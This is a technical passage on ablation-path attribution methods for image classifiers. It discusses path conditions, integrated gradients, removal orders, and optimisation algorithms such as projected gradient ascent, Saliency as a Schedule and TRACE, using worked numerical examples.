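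Any schedule that fixes the area at each moment and applies to every path would prevent waiting, as constant speed does. But the schedule determines how much each stage counts, so changing it can change the ranking. In the four-region example, the order A, D, C, B scores 0.725 at constant speed, and the order D, C, B, A scores 0.7125. Suppose instead that the area at time t must be the square root of t, so that the path removes the first regions quickly and spends more time on the last ones. The four stages then last 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16 of the time. The second order now scores higher, with 0.597 against 0.594, because it ends with A, which scores 0.4 on its own. Constant speed is the convention that gives each share of the image the same weight.

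### When constant speed makes the endpoints redundant

If every mask value lies between 0 and 1, constant speed already implies the endpoint conditions. At t = 0 the area, which is the average mask value, is 0. Since no value is negative, all of them must be 0. At t = 1 the area is 1, and since no value exceeds 1, all of them must be 1. The path therefore starts at x0 and ends at x1 even without separate conditions requiring it.

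Sagemüller and Verdier's definition, however, allows a mask value to be any real number, so it needs the endpoint conditions. A mask with value 0.5 on A, −0.5 on D and 0 on B and C has area 0, but the blended image isn't x0. A is halfway to the baseline, and D becomes 1.5 · x0 − 0.5 · x1, which exaggerates the difference between the image and the baseline. If all four values then rise by t, the path is monotone and has constant speed, but it starts and ends at the wrong images. Together, the endpoint conditions and monotonicity keep every value between 0 and 1, because each value starts at 0, ends at 1 and never decreases.

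For smooth paths, Sagemüller and Verdier also give an equivalent form of the conditions that makes this overlap easier to see. It describes a path by how fast each mask value rises at each moment. The table below gives a coarse version of this description for a path that fades A and D together during the first half, then removes C and finally B. Each entry is the rise in a region's mask value during one quarter of the path.

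| Region | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Monotonicity means that no entry is negative. The endpoint conditions make every row add up to 1, because each region goes from fully kept to fully replaced. Constant speed makes every column add up to 1, because a quarter of the image is replaced in each quarter of the time. Mathematicians call such a table doubly stochastic. The uniform fade has 0.25 in every cell. A path that stays at x0 for the first three quarters of the time and replaces everything in the last quarter has column totals of 0, 0, 0 and 4, although its rows still add up to 1.

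The endpoint conditions are redundant because of how the entries add up. If each of the four columns sums to 1, the entries total 4. If no mask value can rise by more than 1, no row can sum to more than 1, so the four rows can total 4 only if each sums to exactly 1.

### Integrated gradients: fixed endpoints without a fixed speed

Paths between a baseline and an image were in use before ablation paths, in methods that need no condition on speed. The best known is integrated gradients, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It gives each pixel a number, called its attribution, for how much the pixel contributed to the score. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the image, which is the uniform fade in reverse, and adds up the gradient of the score along the way:

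attribution of pixel i = (x0 − x1 at pixel i) · ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

For a curved path γ(α), the attribution of pixel i becomes the integral of ∂F/∂γᵢ · dγᵢ/dα, where dγᵢ/dα is the speed at which the pixel changes. By the chain rule, the sum of these products over all pixels is the rate at which the score changes, so the attributions add up to F(x0) − F(x1). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

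This sum depends only on where the path starts and ends. If the path stopped before reaching x0, the attributions would explain the score of the image where it stopped. The path's speed doesn't affect the sum or the individual attributions. Moving twice as fast doubles the second factor but halves the time, and waiting adds nothing because the second factor is then 0. The retaining score has no such factor, so waiting at a high-scoring image adds to it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) accordingly defines a path as any continuous, piecewise smooth curve from the baseline to the image, with no requirement on its speed.

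Changing the speed of a path can change the average of F along it without changing the attributions. Take F = y1 · y2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an image of (1, 1). If the path follows the straight line at an even speed, each input gets an attribution of 0.5, and the average of F is 1/3. If it follows the same line but starts slowly, with both inputs equal to α², the attributions are still 0.5 each, but the average of F falls to 1/5.

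Even so, the two approaches are related. Sagemüller and Verdier show that integrated gradients follows from the derivative of the retaining score at the uniform fade, averaged over time. The sign is reversed because their path runs from the image to the baseline. A positive attribution for a pixel therefore means that keeping slightly more of it throughout the path than the uniform fade does would raise the retaining score.

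The average of F also appears when the starting point of integrated gradients varies. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) replaces the baseline with points drawn at random from the straight line and averages the resulting attributions. Their sum is F(x0) minus the average score at the sampled points, instead of F(x0) − F(x1). For y1 · y2, the sum is 2/3 instead of 1 when every point is equally likely. If the sampling favours points near the baseline in the same way as the slow start above, the sum is 4/5. The sampling distribution therefore plays the same role here as timing does in the retaining score.

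Fixed endpoints determine the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the pixels. If a path for y1 · y2 changes the first input completely and then the second, the attributions are 0 and 1 instead of 0.5 each. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* gives a more extreme example, where the path first goes around the edge of the square n times.

According to that 2022 paper's calculation, each clockwise lap adds 1 to the first attribution and subtracts 1 from the second, so after n laps they are 0.5 + n and 0.5 − n, which still sum to 1. Requiring each input to move in only one direction rules out such laps.

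More recent work looks for better paths between the same endpoints. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, object that completeness lets large positive and negative attributions cancel out. They add the condition that the absolute values of the attributions must sum to the absolute change in score. Their method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, bends the path away from regions where the score changes steeply. They also state a theorem that a path meets the new condition exactly when it is a shortest path under a distance based on the classifier's gradient. The theorem can't hold in general. For F = 2 · y1 − y2, no path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) meets the condition, because every path gives attributions of 2 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 3, while the score changes by 1. However, Salek and Enguehard recommend the condition mainly for classifiers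 whose features all support the prediction, and in this example y2 lowers the score.

In *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead prefer the path that concentrates the attributions on a few pixels. For three features, they would choose attributions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, although both sets add up to 1. They search among paths that replace a fixed number of pixels at each step and replace every pixel exactly once. These paths meet all three of Sagemüller and Verdier's conditions in a stepwise form. An image with four regions, replaced one at a time, has 24 such paths. To keep the sum of the attributions accurate, Zhang and colleagues also limit how much the pixel values may change in a single step, and shrink any step that exceeds the limit. Unlike constant speed, this limit depends on how much the image visibly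 changes, so replacing an even sky with its identical blurred copy would not count toward it.

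## Requiring that removed pixels stay removed

Constant speed determines how much of the image a path has replaced at each moment, but not which part. If it were the only condition, the mask at t = 0.5 could be any mask of area 0.5, whatever the mask at t = 0.49 looked like. Maximising the retaining score would then mean searching separately at each moment for the best mask of the required area, much as Fong and colleagues do to find extremal perturbations.

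In the four-region example, these separate searches keep ABC when a quarter of the image is removed, BC when half is removed, and A when three quarters are removed. Including the full image, ABCD, the average score is (0.9 + 0.95 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.7875, the highest possible for masks with these areas. But A is removed between ABC and BC and then returns as the only region left.

Monotonicity rules this out by requiring each kept set to lie inside the previous one. Separate searches can produce 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 combinations of sets with three, two and one regions, but only 24 are nested, one for each order of removal.

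| Kept sets | Nested | Retaining score |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD, ABC, BC, A | No | 0.7875 |
| ABCD, ABC, BC, B or C | Yes | 0.7375 |
| ABCD, ABC, AB or AC, A | Yes | 0.7125 |

The best nested path scores 0.05 less than the separate searches. It never shows A alone, although A is the best single region, because a path that ends with A must skip BC. Skipping BC loses 0.3 at the half-way stage and gains only 0.2 at the last stage.

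In this example, requiring the sets to be nested does not change the best dissipating score for deletion. The lowest-scoring sets of three, two and one regions include ACD, CD and D, which are already nested and give a score of 0.575.

### The cost of a single order

Optimisation theorists have studied the same problem outside image classification. Read backwards, from the baseline to the image, a nested path adds one region at a time, and we want the kept set to be good at every size. In *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization*, Bernstein, Disser and Groß (2017) divide the value of the best set of each size by the value of the order's set of that size, and judge the order by the largest of these ratios. If the largest ratio is 1, the order passes through a best set at every size.

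Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026) prove in *Incremental Submodular Maximization* that an order with a ratio of about 1.373 or less always exists if adding an element never lowers a set's value, and never raises the value of a larger set more than that of a smaller set inside it. They also give a case in which no order gets below 1.25, so some loss can be unavoidable even under these conditions. The greedy method, which always adds the element with the largest immediate gain, guarantees only 1.582. Their better method needs the best set of every size as input, so it mainly proves that a good order exists.

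Classifier scores don't have to satisfy either assumption. In our example, adding D to ABC lowers the score, and C adds 0.2 on its own but 0.7 when B is already there. The lowest possible worst ratio is 1.5, which is above 1.373. The order that achieves it keeps A, then AB, then ABC, and falls short only when two regions are kept, where it scores 0.6 instead of 0.9. The path with the best retaining score has a worst ratio of 2, because the single region it ends with scores 0.2 instead of 0.4. So whether A should appear alone depends on whether we compare ratios or average the scores.

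Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show that real classifiers break the first assumption too. A small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug was enough for ResNet50 to classify it as "ladybug". Adding a few more of the photograph's pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although ResNet50 labels the full image "ladybug". In a picture of a washbasin, one part of the image scored about 0.75, and adding further pixels lowered this to 0.6, even though the classifier also labelled those pixels "washbasin" on their own. Requiring a path to be monotone doesn't prevent this, because monotonicity is a condition on the path's masks. A nested path through the ladybug image could lose the class and later regain it.

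Without any assumptions, the worst ratio has no upper limit. Bernstein and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose valuable route carries nothing until both of its links are in place. The same can happen with an image. Suppose B and C score 1 together but 0 separately, and A scores 0.01 alone or with one of them. An order that starts with A scores 0.01 at two regions, where the best pair scores 1. An order that starts with B or C scores 0 at one region, where A alone scores 0.01. This makes the ratio infinite but lowers the retaining score by only 0.01 / 4 = 0.0025. The retaining score seems more sensible here because it depends on both the size of a loss and how long it lasts.

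Bernstein and colleagues do prove a limit of 2.618 for a class of problems that excludes such combined effects. The class must meet two other conditions, and every set must contain an element whose removal lowers the set's value by no more than that value divided by the number of elements. BC fails this test in our example, because its value of 0.9 divided by two regions is 0.45, and removing either region lowers the value by 0.7.

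On real images, the best masks may often be close to nested anyway. In several of Fong and colleagues' examples, including an impala and a spider, the evidence builds up steadily as the area grows, but these examples were selected. Their finding that the best score almost never falls as the area grows would hold even if no mask contained another.

### Removal times

On a saturated path, every mask value is 0 or 1. Monotonicity then means that each pixel switches from 0 to 1 exactly once, at its removal time τ. The removal times determine the whole path, because the mask at time t is 1 wherever τ ≤ t and 0 elsewhere. Constant speed means that a fraction t of the pixels has been removed by time t, so the removal times are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

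With a finite number of pixels, each pixel needs a short fade to keep the speed constant, and we can use the end of that fade as its removal time. For the order D, A, C, B, the removal times are 0.25 for D, 0.5 for A, 0.75 for C and 1 for B. The removal times also make a natural heat map, since each pixel has exactly one.

The separate searches don't give A a single removal time, because A is removed twice. We could still add up their masks, as Fong and colleagues do when they need one map from several areas. In the example, A, B and C would each appear in three of the four kept sets and D in one. The sum would therefore give A, B and C equal weight, and wouldn't show that A works best alone while B and C only work together.

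Removal times can mislead as well. B and C have different times even though they are interchangeable in the score table, and swapping them gives the same retaining score. The times also don't measure how much a region contributes. Removing C lowers the score by 0.7 when only B remains, but by 0.3 when the rest of the image is intact.

### The path as a table of rates

Removal times don't work for paths on which pixels fade gradually. The table of rises in the previous section covers these paths too, and Sagemüller and Verdier give its exact form for paths that change smoothly. If ψ(t, r) is the rate at which the mask value of pixel r rises at time t, the three path conditions become:

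- ψ(t, r) ≥ 0 for every time and pixel.
- ∫ ψ(t, r) dr = 1 at every time t, where the integral is the average over all pixels.
- ∫ ψ(t, r) dt = 1 for every pixel r, from t = 0 to t = 1.

Integrating the rates from 0 to t recovers the mask: φ(t, r) = ∫₀ᵗ ψ(s, r) ds. For a fixed pixel, ψ has the form of a probability distribution over the pixel's removal time. On a saturated path, the whole distribution is concentrated at a single time.

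The coarse 4 × 4 tables below show three sequences of masks side by side. Each cell lists how much one region's mask value rises during the four quarters.

| Region | Order D, A, C, B | Uniform fade | Separate searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0, 1, −1, 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| D | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
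| Total | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The separate searches meet both sum conditions, since every region ends up fully replaced and each quarter of the path replaces a net quarter of the image. They violate only the requirement that removed pixels stay removed, at the −1, where A comes back.

The table for a strict order of removal has a single 1 in each row and each column, and 0 elsewhere. This is called a permutation table, and four regions have 24 of them. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every table with nonnegative entries whose rows and columns add up to 1 is a weighted average of permutation tables. So every ablation path at this resolution is a mixture of removal orders.

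We can find such a mixture by choosing an order whose four cells are all positive in the table, subtracting as much of that order as the smallest of the four cells allows, and repeating with what is left. Each round empties at least one cell, so the procedure ends. For example, a path that fades A and D together, then removes C and then B, is half A, D, C, B and half D, A, C, B. The mixture isn't always unique. The uniform fade is an equal mixture of A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; C, D, A, B; and D, A, B, C, but it is also an equal mixture of all 24 orders.

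This averages the masks rather than the scores. When A and D are both half faded, the classifier receives an image that neither strict order contains, and its score on that image could be higher or lower than the scores along both orders. If the score changed in proportion to the mask values, some strict order would always be among the best paths, but with a real classifier, a path with partly faded regions may be better than every strict order.

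### The distance between two masks

The distance between two masks on a path, defined as the average absolute difference between their pixel values, equals the time between them. This lemma comes from the 2022 version of Sagemüller and Verdier's paper and has a short proof.

If t0 < t1, monotonicity means the mask at t1 minus the mask at t0 is nonnegative at every pixel, so it equals its absolute value. The average absolute difference between the masks is therefore the difference between their areas, which is t1 − t0 because the path has constant speed.

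Without monotonicity, pixels can return, and the distance is then the elapsed time plus twice the area that has returned. The area counts twice because the returning pixels add to the distance, and so do the extra pixels removed to make up for them. In the separate searches, the step from BC to A takes a quarter of the path but changes three regions, so the distance is 0.75 = 0.25 + 2 × 0.25. At constant speed, the lemma therefore holds for every pair of times only if no pixels return, apart from a set of zero area.

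This makes changes in the score easier to interpret. Between t = 0.5 and t = 0.6, a saturated path removes 10% of the image and restores nothing, so any change in the score comes from losing those pixels. When BC becomes B, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 because C was removed. When BC becomes A, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, but B and C were removed and A was restored, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. But the lemma doesn't limit where the changes happen, so the 10% may be one compact patch or thousands of scattered pixels.

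### When the evidence does not nest

Sagemüller and Verdier argue that monotonicity makes the explanations along a path "form a consistent picture", but the classifier's evidence may not fit into one order. If the class survives whenever the score is at least 0.4, our example has two minimal sufficient sets, A and BC, and an order of removal can't express that either set is enough. A path that ends with B or C removes A while the score is still high, which makes A look nearly irrelevant.

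Such alternatives are common in photographs. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) searched for separate regions that each gave the same top class as the full image when a fixed colour covered everything else. For ResNet50, they found at least two non-overlapping regions in about 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs. This count included regions that kept the top class with low confidence. When each region also had to keep at least 90% of the original confidence, the share fell to about 48%.

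One of their photographs shows a tennis player. Two regions that include part of the racket were each enough for the label "racket", with a confidence of about 0.23, and so was a piece of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. Minimal sufficient regions never contain one another, since the larger one would then not be minimal, so a nested path can pass through at most one of these three. If it passed through one of the racket regions, the user would not learn that the piece of the shorts is also enough, which is probably the most useful fact about this classification.

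Removing a sufficient patch from the full image can reveal that alternatives exist. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which a small patch is enough for the class, yet removing it leaves the confidence unchanged, so the classifier must have other evidence. In our example, removing BC from the full image leaves AD with a score of 0.4, which shows that the best path does not capture all the evidence.

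*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single removal order with a graph that can show several. The method divides each image into 7 × 7 patches and searches for several minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the original confidence. Each minimal set starts a branch of the graph, and each step along a branch removes one patch and gives the new confidence, so the sets along a branch are nested. In a study, 100 participants predicted which of two partly covered images would score higher, and those who saw these graphs did better than those who saw ordinary heat maps. The study didn't test ablation paths, which also show how the score changes as parts disappear.

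Showing every alternative is difficult because there can be so many. Chockler and colleagues prove that an image with n parts can have as many minimal sufficient sets as there are ways to choose half of the parts, which is 6 for four regions and about 63 trillion for 49 patches. Real images have far fewer, but Shitole and colleagues themselves warn that simply displaying many explanations can overwhelm users, and their graphs show only a selected sample. A single nested path is easier to follow and check, and seems a reasonable default as long as nobody takes early removal as proof that a region doesn't matter. Testing whether a region matters requires running the classifier on other combinations of regions, such as A alone.

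## Computing a path that meets the conditions

The four-region example has only 24 removal orders, so a program can try them all, but an image with 64 regions has about 10^89, which is too many to try. A practical method must either improve a path gradually or build a path one region at a time, while meeting the path conditions.

### Projected gradient ascent

Sagemüller and Verdier improve a whole path in small steps and repair it after each one. They start from the uniform fade, which meets all three conditions, and repeat the following round:

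1. At each time, blend the image with the current mask and compute the gradient g, which measures how F responds to each pixel's colour.
2. Subtract the average of g over the image, so that the update leaves the mask's area unchanged.
3. Multiply the result by x1 − x0 and change the mask by a small multiple of it.
4. Smooth the mask, which makes adversarial masks less likely.
5. Push the mask values toward 0 or 1.
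6. Restore monotonicity for each pixel separately.
7. Clamp all values to the range from 0 to 1.
8. Re-time the path, so that the area at time t is t again.

Step 6 treats a pixel's mask values as a sequence in time. Suppose an update leaves one pixel with the values 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. A standard repair repeatedly replaces falling stretches with their averages until no value falls, which here gives 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.45, 0.6 and 1. The result is the nondecreasing sequence with the smallest squared distance from the original. Replacing each value with the highest so far would also work, but it would always err toward removing the pixel.

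The repairs must be ordered so that no step undoes an earlier one. Clamping a nondecreasing sequence leaves it nondecreasing. Re-timing only selects or mixes masks that are already in order, so it preserves monotonicity and keeps the values between 0 and 1. Re-timing comes last because all the other repairs can change the area. The eight steps always produce a valid path, but not necessarily the one closest to the updated path.

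One run takes about 50 rounds with about 20 classifier evaluations each, or roughly 1,000 evaluations. Each evaluation also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient, so the method requires access to the network's internals. The repairs take little compute because they don't involve the classifier.

### The sign, the area and the endpoints

Anyone who implements the printed algorithm should check three details, starting with the sign of the update. Under the blending formula, increasing a pixel's mask value changes F at the rate g · (x1 − x0), summed over the colour channels. Maximising the retaining score therefore requires adding the update to the mask. Subtracting it is correct for the dissipating score, or when g is the gradient of a loss such as −F.

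The printed order of steps 2 and 3 also usually fails to preserve the area. The average of g − mean(g) is zero, but multiplying by x1 − x0 can make it nonzero when x1 − x0 varies between pixels. The table shows an invented grey image whose baseline is darker than the original in every region.

| Region | g | x1 − x0 | Effect of masking, g · (x1 − x0) | Mean subtracted before multiplying | Mean subtracted after multiplying |
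|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| B | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | −0.25 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

Masking A lowers the score most, so the update should keep more of A and less of B. Subtracting the mean after multiplying does this, leaves the area unchanged, and never lowers the score if the step is small enough. Subtracting the mean before multiplying increases the area and removes more of A. Re-timing later corrects the area but not the choice of region.

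The simplest way to keep the endpoints fixed is to leave the masks at t = 0 and t = 1 out of the update. An update at t = 0 would raise some mask values above 0, and clamping would not return them to 0. The monotonicity repair may still average an endpoint with its neighbours, but this can only push the first value below 0 or the last above 1, and clamping then restores them to 0 and 1.

### Convex paths and non-convex scores

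The set of ablation paths is convex, which means that any weighted average of two valid paths is also valid. If two masks both have area t, so does their average, and the average of two nondecreasing sequences is also nondecreasing. Every path has the same endpoints, so averaging leaves them unchanged.

Averaging two paths can give a lower retaining score than either path has, because F can curve in any direction. Suppose an image has two equal halves, and F is the average of the squares of their visible shares. Removing one half and then the other gives a retaining score of 5/12, or about 0.42, whichever half goes first. The average of these two paths is the uniform fade, which scores 1/3.

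The uniform fade is also the starting point of the search, and in this example the search stays there because both halves have the same gradient at every time, so subtracting the mean leaves zero. Real images are not perfectly symmetric, but a small initial difference could still determine which of several removal orders the search finds. Convexity makes it easy to keep the search among valid paths, but it does not guarantee that the search will reach the best one.

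A high score also doesn't require a saturated path. Suppose a classifier recognises an image as long as both halves are at least 40% visible. The uniform fade preserves the class until t = 0.6, while removing one half first preserves it only until t = 0.3. Maximising the score didn't reliably produce saturation, so Sagemüller and Verdier had to encourage it with a separate step. This step can make the path easier to read while lowering its score somewhat.

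The function 3m² − 2m³, where m is the mask value, saturates the mask by pushing values toward 0 or 1. It turns 0.2 into about 0.10 and 0.8 into about 0.90. However, it changes every pixel in the uniform fade equally, so re-timing restores the same fade. The gradient must create differences between pixels before saturation can enlarge them. If saturation is too strong in the early rounds, it may enlarge differences that the search would otherwise have corrected.

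### One map for all the masks

A path can also satisfy monotonicity by construction. Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency as a Schedule*, a 2024 conference paper, optimise a single map with one importance value per pixel and derive every mask from it. They smooth the map and sharpen its transitions, then compute

keep value of a pixel in mask j = σ(importance − tⱼ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tⱼ is a threshold shared by all pixels. The mask in the convention used here is 1 minus the keep value. Lowering the threshold raises every keep value, so each mask in the sequence reveals at least as much of every pixel as the one before. A very high threshold hides the whole image and a very low one reveals it.

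The thresholds control the speed. With 20 masks, the program chooses t₁ to keep 5% of the image, t₂ to keep 10%, and so on up to 100%. It recomputes all the thresholds after each update to the map. No area penalty is necessary because each mask's size is fixed. The untouched image appears only at the end of the sequence, where it contributes the same amount for every map.

Singh and Namboodiri measure size as the average of the squared keep values. This equals the share of the image kept only if the mask is saturated, meaning every keep value is 0 or 1. Suppose the map has the values 3 for B, 2 for C, 1 for A and −1 for D. At a nominal size of 50%, the threshold is about 0.42 and the keep values are 0.93, 0.83, 0.64 and 0.19. Their plain average is 0.65, so the mask keeps almost two thirds of the image. If we multiply the map by ten and keep the same nominal size, the mask keeps almost all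 of B and C, about 5% of A and almost none of D, and the plain average is 0.51.

The spread of the map therefore controls saturation, and soft masks gain a small advantage because they show more than their nominal share. Using the plain average instead would give constant speed as Sagemüller and Verdier define it. Re-timing the finished path would have the same effect on its final score, but soft masks would still have their advantage during the search.

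The loss sums the classifier's outputs before softmax along the path. Insertion mode adds the most important pixels first and maximises these outputs, which corresponds to the retaining score. Deletion mode removes the most important pixels first and minimises the outputs. A combined mode does both with one map, although the best order for each may differ. In the four-region example, ranking the regions B, C, A, D gives the best retaining score, 0.7375, and a dissipating score of 0.525 when B is removed first. Ranking them B, A, C, D raises the dissipating score to 0.575 but lowers the retaining score to 0.6625. With equal weights, the first ranking would do better in the combined mode.

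Singh and Namboodiri also criticise two earlier methods, IGOS and IGOS++, for covering only part of the path. These methods test a sequence of masked images that runs from the fully hidden image to the mask they are optimising. If that mask keeps B and C, the images in between show B and C at partial strength, and none shows A or D. The sequence is nested but never reaches the untouched image, so areas larger than the mask keeps go untested, and the methods need a size penalty to stop the final mask from growing. Scaling the whole mask at once also leaves the intermediate images blurred all over.

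This criticism follows from how the methods work, but the numerical experiments don't test it. They compare the schedule with integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, while IGOS++ and extremal perturbations appear only in a few example pictures. The data sets are MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). The table gives the average score as the top-ranked pixels appear minus the average score as they disappear.

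| Data set | Network | Saliency as a Schedule | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet8 | 0.463 | 0.476 |
| MNIST | VGG16 | 0.549 | 0.542 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet8 | 0.443 | 0.365 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.615 | 0.469 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet8 | 0.490 | 0.350 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.391 |

When insertion and deletion are also counted separately, the schedule wins 15 of 18 comparisons. All three losses are on MNIST, where integrated gradients has higher insertion scores on both networks (0.738 against 0.663 and 0.899 against 0.808) and guided backpropagation has a better combined score on ResNet8. Singh and Namboodiri do not explain these losses. The schedule wins by large margins on CIFAR, but it has an advantage over the other four methods because the test measures nearly the same quantities that the schedule optimises.

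The search takes a lot of computation. On the small images, 200 iterations with 20 masks in the combined mode require 8,000 masked images. For ImageNet photographs, 800 iterations require 16,000 with insertion alone, each with a backward pass. The same search can also explain other outputs. Singh and Namboodiri used it to minimise the difference between a layer's response to the masked image and its response to the original. They found that early fully connected layers also responded to the trees around a snake and to a cat beside a dog, while the final class score depended mostly on the main object.

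### Adding regions one at a time

Greedy search builds a path backwards, from the baseline to the image, adding at each step the region that raises the score most. The kept sets are nested because the search never removes a region. It needs no gradient, so it also works on a classifier that returns only scores.

In the four-region example, greedy search starts with A and so misses BC, which gives a retaining score of 0.7125 instead of the best possible 0.7375. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, try to avoid such mistakes by searching for a good set before they order its regions. Their method, TRACE, fixes the number of regions to keep, k, and works as follows:

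1. Give every region the same preference value, 0.
2. Draw 32 random sets of exactly k regions, favouring regions with higher preference values.
3. Run the classifier on each set with everything else replaced by the baseline, and select the seven sets with the highest scores.
4. Raise the preference values of regions that appear often in those seven sets and lower the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been five rounds, then return the best set seen in any round.

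For an image with 64 regions and k = 8, the value for a region that appears in five of the seven best sets rises from 0 to about 0.54 after one round. The value for a region that appears in none of them falls to about −3.5, so later rounds rarely draw that region. Because TRACE scores whole sets, it can find B and C together even though each is weak alone.

The result is still a single mask. To get a full order, Gu and colleagues rank the set's regions greedily and keep the shortest initial part of the ranking that reaches 80% of the set's score. They then add the remaining regions by greedy search. In our example, this finds BC and the best path when k = 2. When k = 3, the best set is ABC, and greedy ranking puts A first again, so the path is no better than before.

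Running TRACE separately at every size would not solve this. The sets it finds don't nest, so the result is a path only with the greedy continuation. In a test on 100 images, the first four regions of the eight-region set overlapped the separately found four-region set by only 43% on average.

The table compares greedy search with and without TRACE on images that the classifiers labelled correctly. Insertion is the average score as the regions appear in order, which matches the retaining score when all regions have equal area. Deletion is the average score as the same regions disappear in that order, so a lower score is better. ResNet-101 is an ordinary classifier, and the two versions of CLIP match images with text. The last row comes from the 100-image test.

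| Classifier | Insertion, greedy | Insertion, with TRACE | Deletion, greedy | Deletion, with TRACE | Classifier calls, greedy | Classifier calls, with TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.130 | 0.142 | about 4,080 | about 3,730 |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.046 | 0.072 | about 4,080 | about 3,580 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.839 | 0.872 | 0.108 | 0.120 | 4,112 | 3,733 |

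TRACE improves insertion and uses somewhat fewer classifier calls, but deletion becomes worse in every row. This is consistent with its default score, which rewards sets that preserve the class but doesn't measure what happens when they are removed. On CLIP RN101, a companion method called CoPAIR reaches a higher insertion score, 0.704. It groups neighbouring regions into larger blocks and tests pairs of blocks. Gu and colleagues suggest that CLIP RN101 relies on broader areas of the image.

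The improvement depends on how the starting set is chosen, not just on giving greedy search fewer regions to order. In the 100-image test, random starting sets lowered the insertion score from 0.839 to between 0.825 and 0.827. Starting sets made by optimising a continuous mask with gradients and then rounding it lowered the score further, to between 0.812 and 0.821. The choice of k mattered moderately, with scores of 0.872 at k = 8 and 0.861 at k = 16.

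TRACE is not guaranteed to find the best set. Gu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of random sets are nearly optimal, 160 independent draws have an 80% chance of including at least one. The chance rises to 98.5% if each round also multiplies the odds of drawing such a set by 1.5, a factor they assumed rather than measured. Their more detailed bound also requires that adding a block of evidence never lowers the main part of the score, which can be false for real classifiers, as the ladybug photograph showed.

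A user who needs only one mask can avoid most of the computation by running TRACE alone, which takes about 160 classifier calls (5 rounds of 32 sets). Gu and colleagues tested this on wrong answers from two visual question-answering models about whether an object was present. Showing each model only the ten selected regions corrected 255 of 270 answers for one and 288 of 300 for the other. Plain greedy search corrected 268 and 298, but it took more than 4,000 calls per image and could succeed at any point along its path.

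### How each method enforces the conditions

| | Projected gradient ascent | Saliency as a Schedule | Greedy search with TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Holds the first and last masks fixed | Uses extreme thresholds | Starts with no regions and adds all of them |
| Monotonicity | Repairs each pixel after every update | Derives all masks from one map | Never takes a region away |
| Constant speed | Re-times the path in every round | Solves for the thresholds in every iteration | Adds one region per step |
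| Saturation | Pushes values toward 0 or 1 | Depends on the spread of the map | Always keeps or replaces whole regions |
| Masked images per explanation | About 1,000, with gradients | 8,000 to 16,000, with gradients | About 3,600 to 3,700, without gradients |

Adding one region per step gives constant speed only if all the regions have the same area. Gu and colleagues use superpixels, which follow the colours and edges of the image and differ in size. A large region takes as much time as a small one unless the user re-times the finished path to fade each region over a time proportional to its area.

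The methods also search different sets of paths. Projected gradient ascent can give every pixel its own schedule, which takes about a million adjustable values for a 224 × 224 image with 20 stored masks. A single map has 50,176 values, one per pixel. All its pixels fade along the same curve, shifted earlier or later, so it can't make one pixel fade slowly and another abruptly. Greedy search orders only 64 regions, but it can't separate a dog's ear from the sofa behind it if both are in the same region.

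The computation figures in the table come from different images, networks and settings, so they don't show which method gives the best path for a given amount of computation. Projected gradient ascent seems the natural choice of the three when gradients are available and pixel-level detail matters, because it enforces constant speed exactly and has the fewest reported evaluations. Greedy search is the only one of the three that works when a classifier returns only scores. PhaseWin is a faster variant of greedy search that doesn't rescore every remaining region after each addition. On ResNet-101, PhaseWin combined with TRACE needed about 1,520 calls and reached an insertion score of 0.821, while plain greedy search needed about 4,080 calls and reached 0.841.

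## How a valid path can still be uninformative

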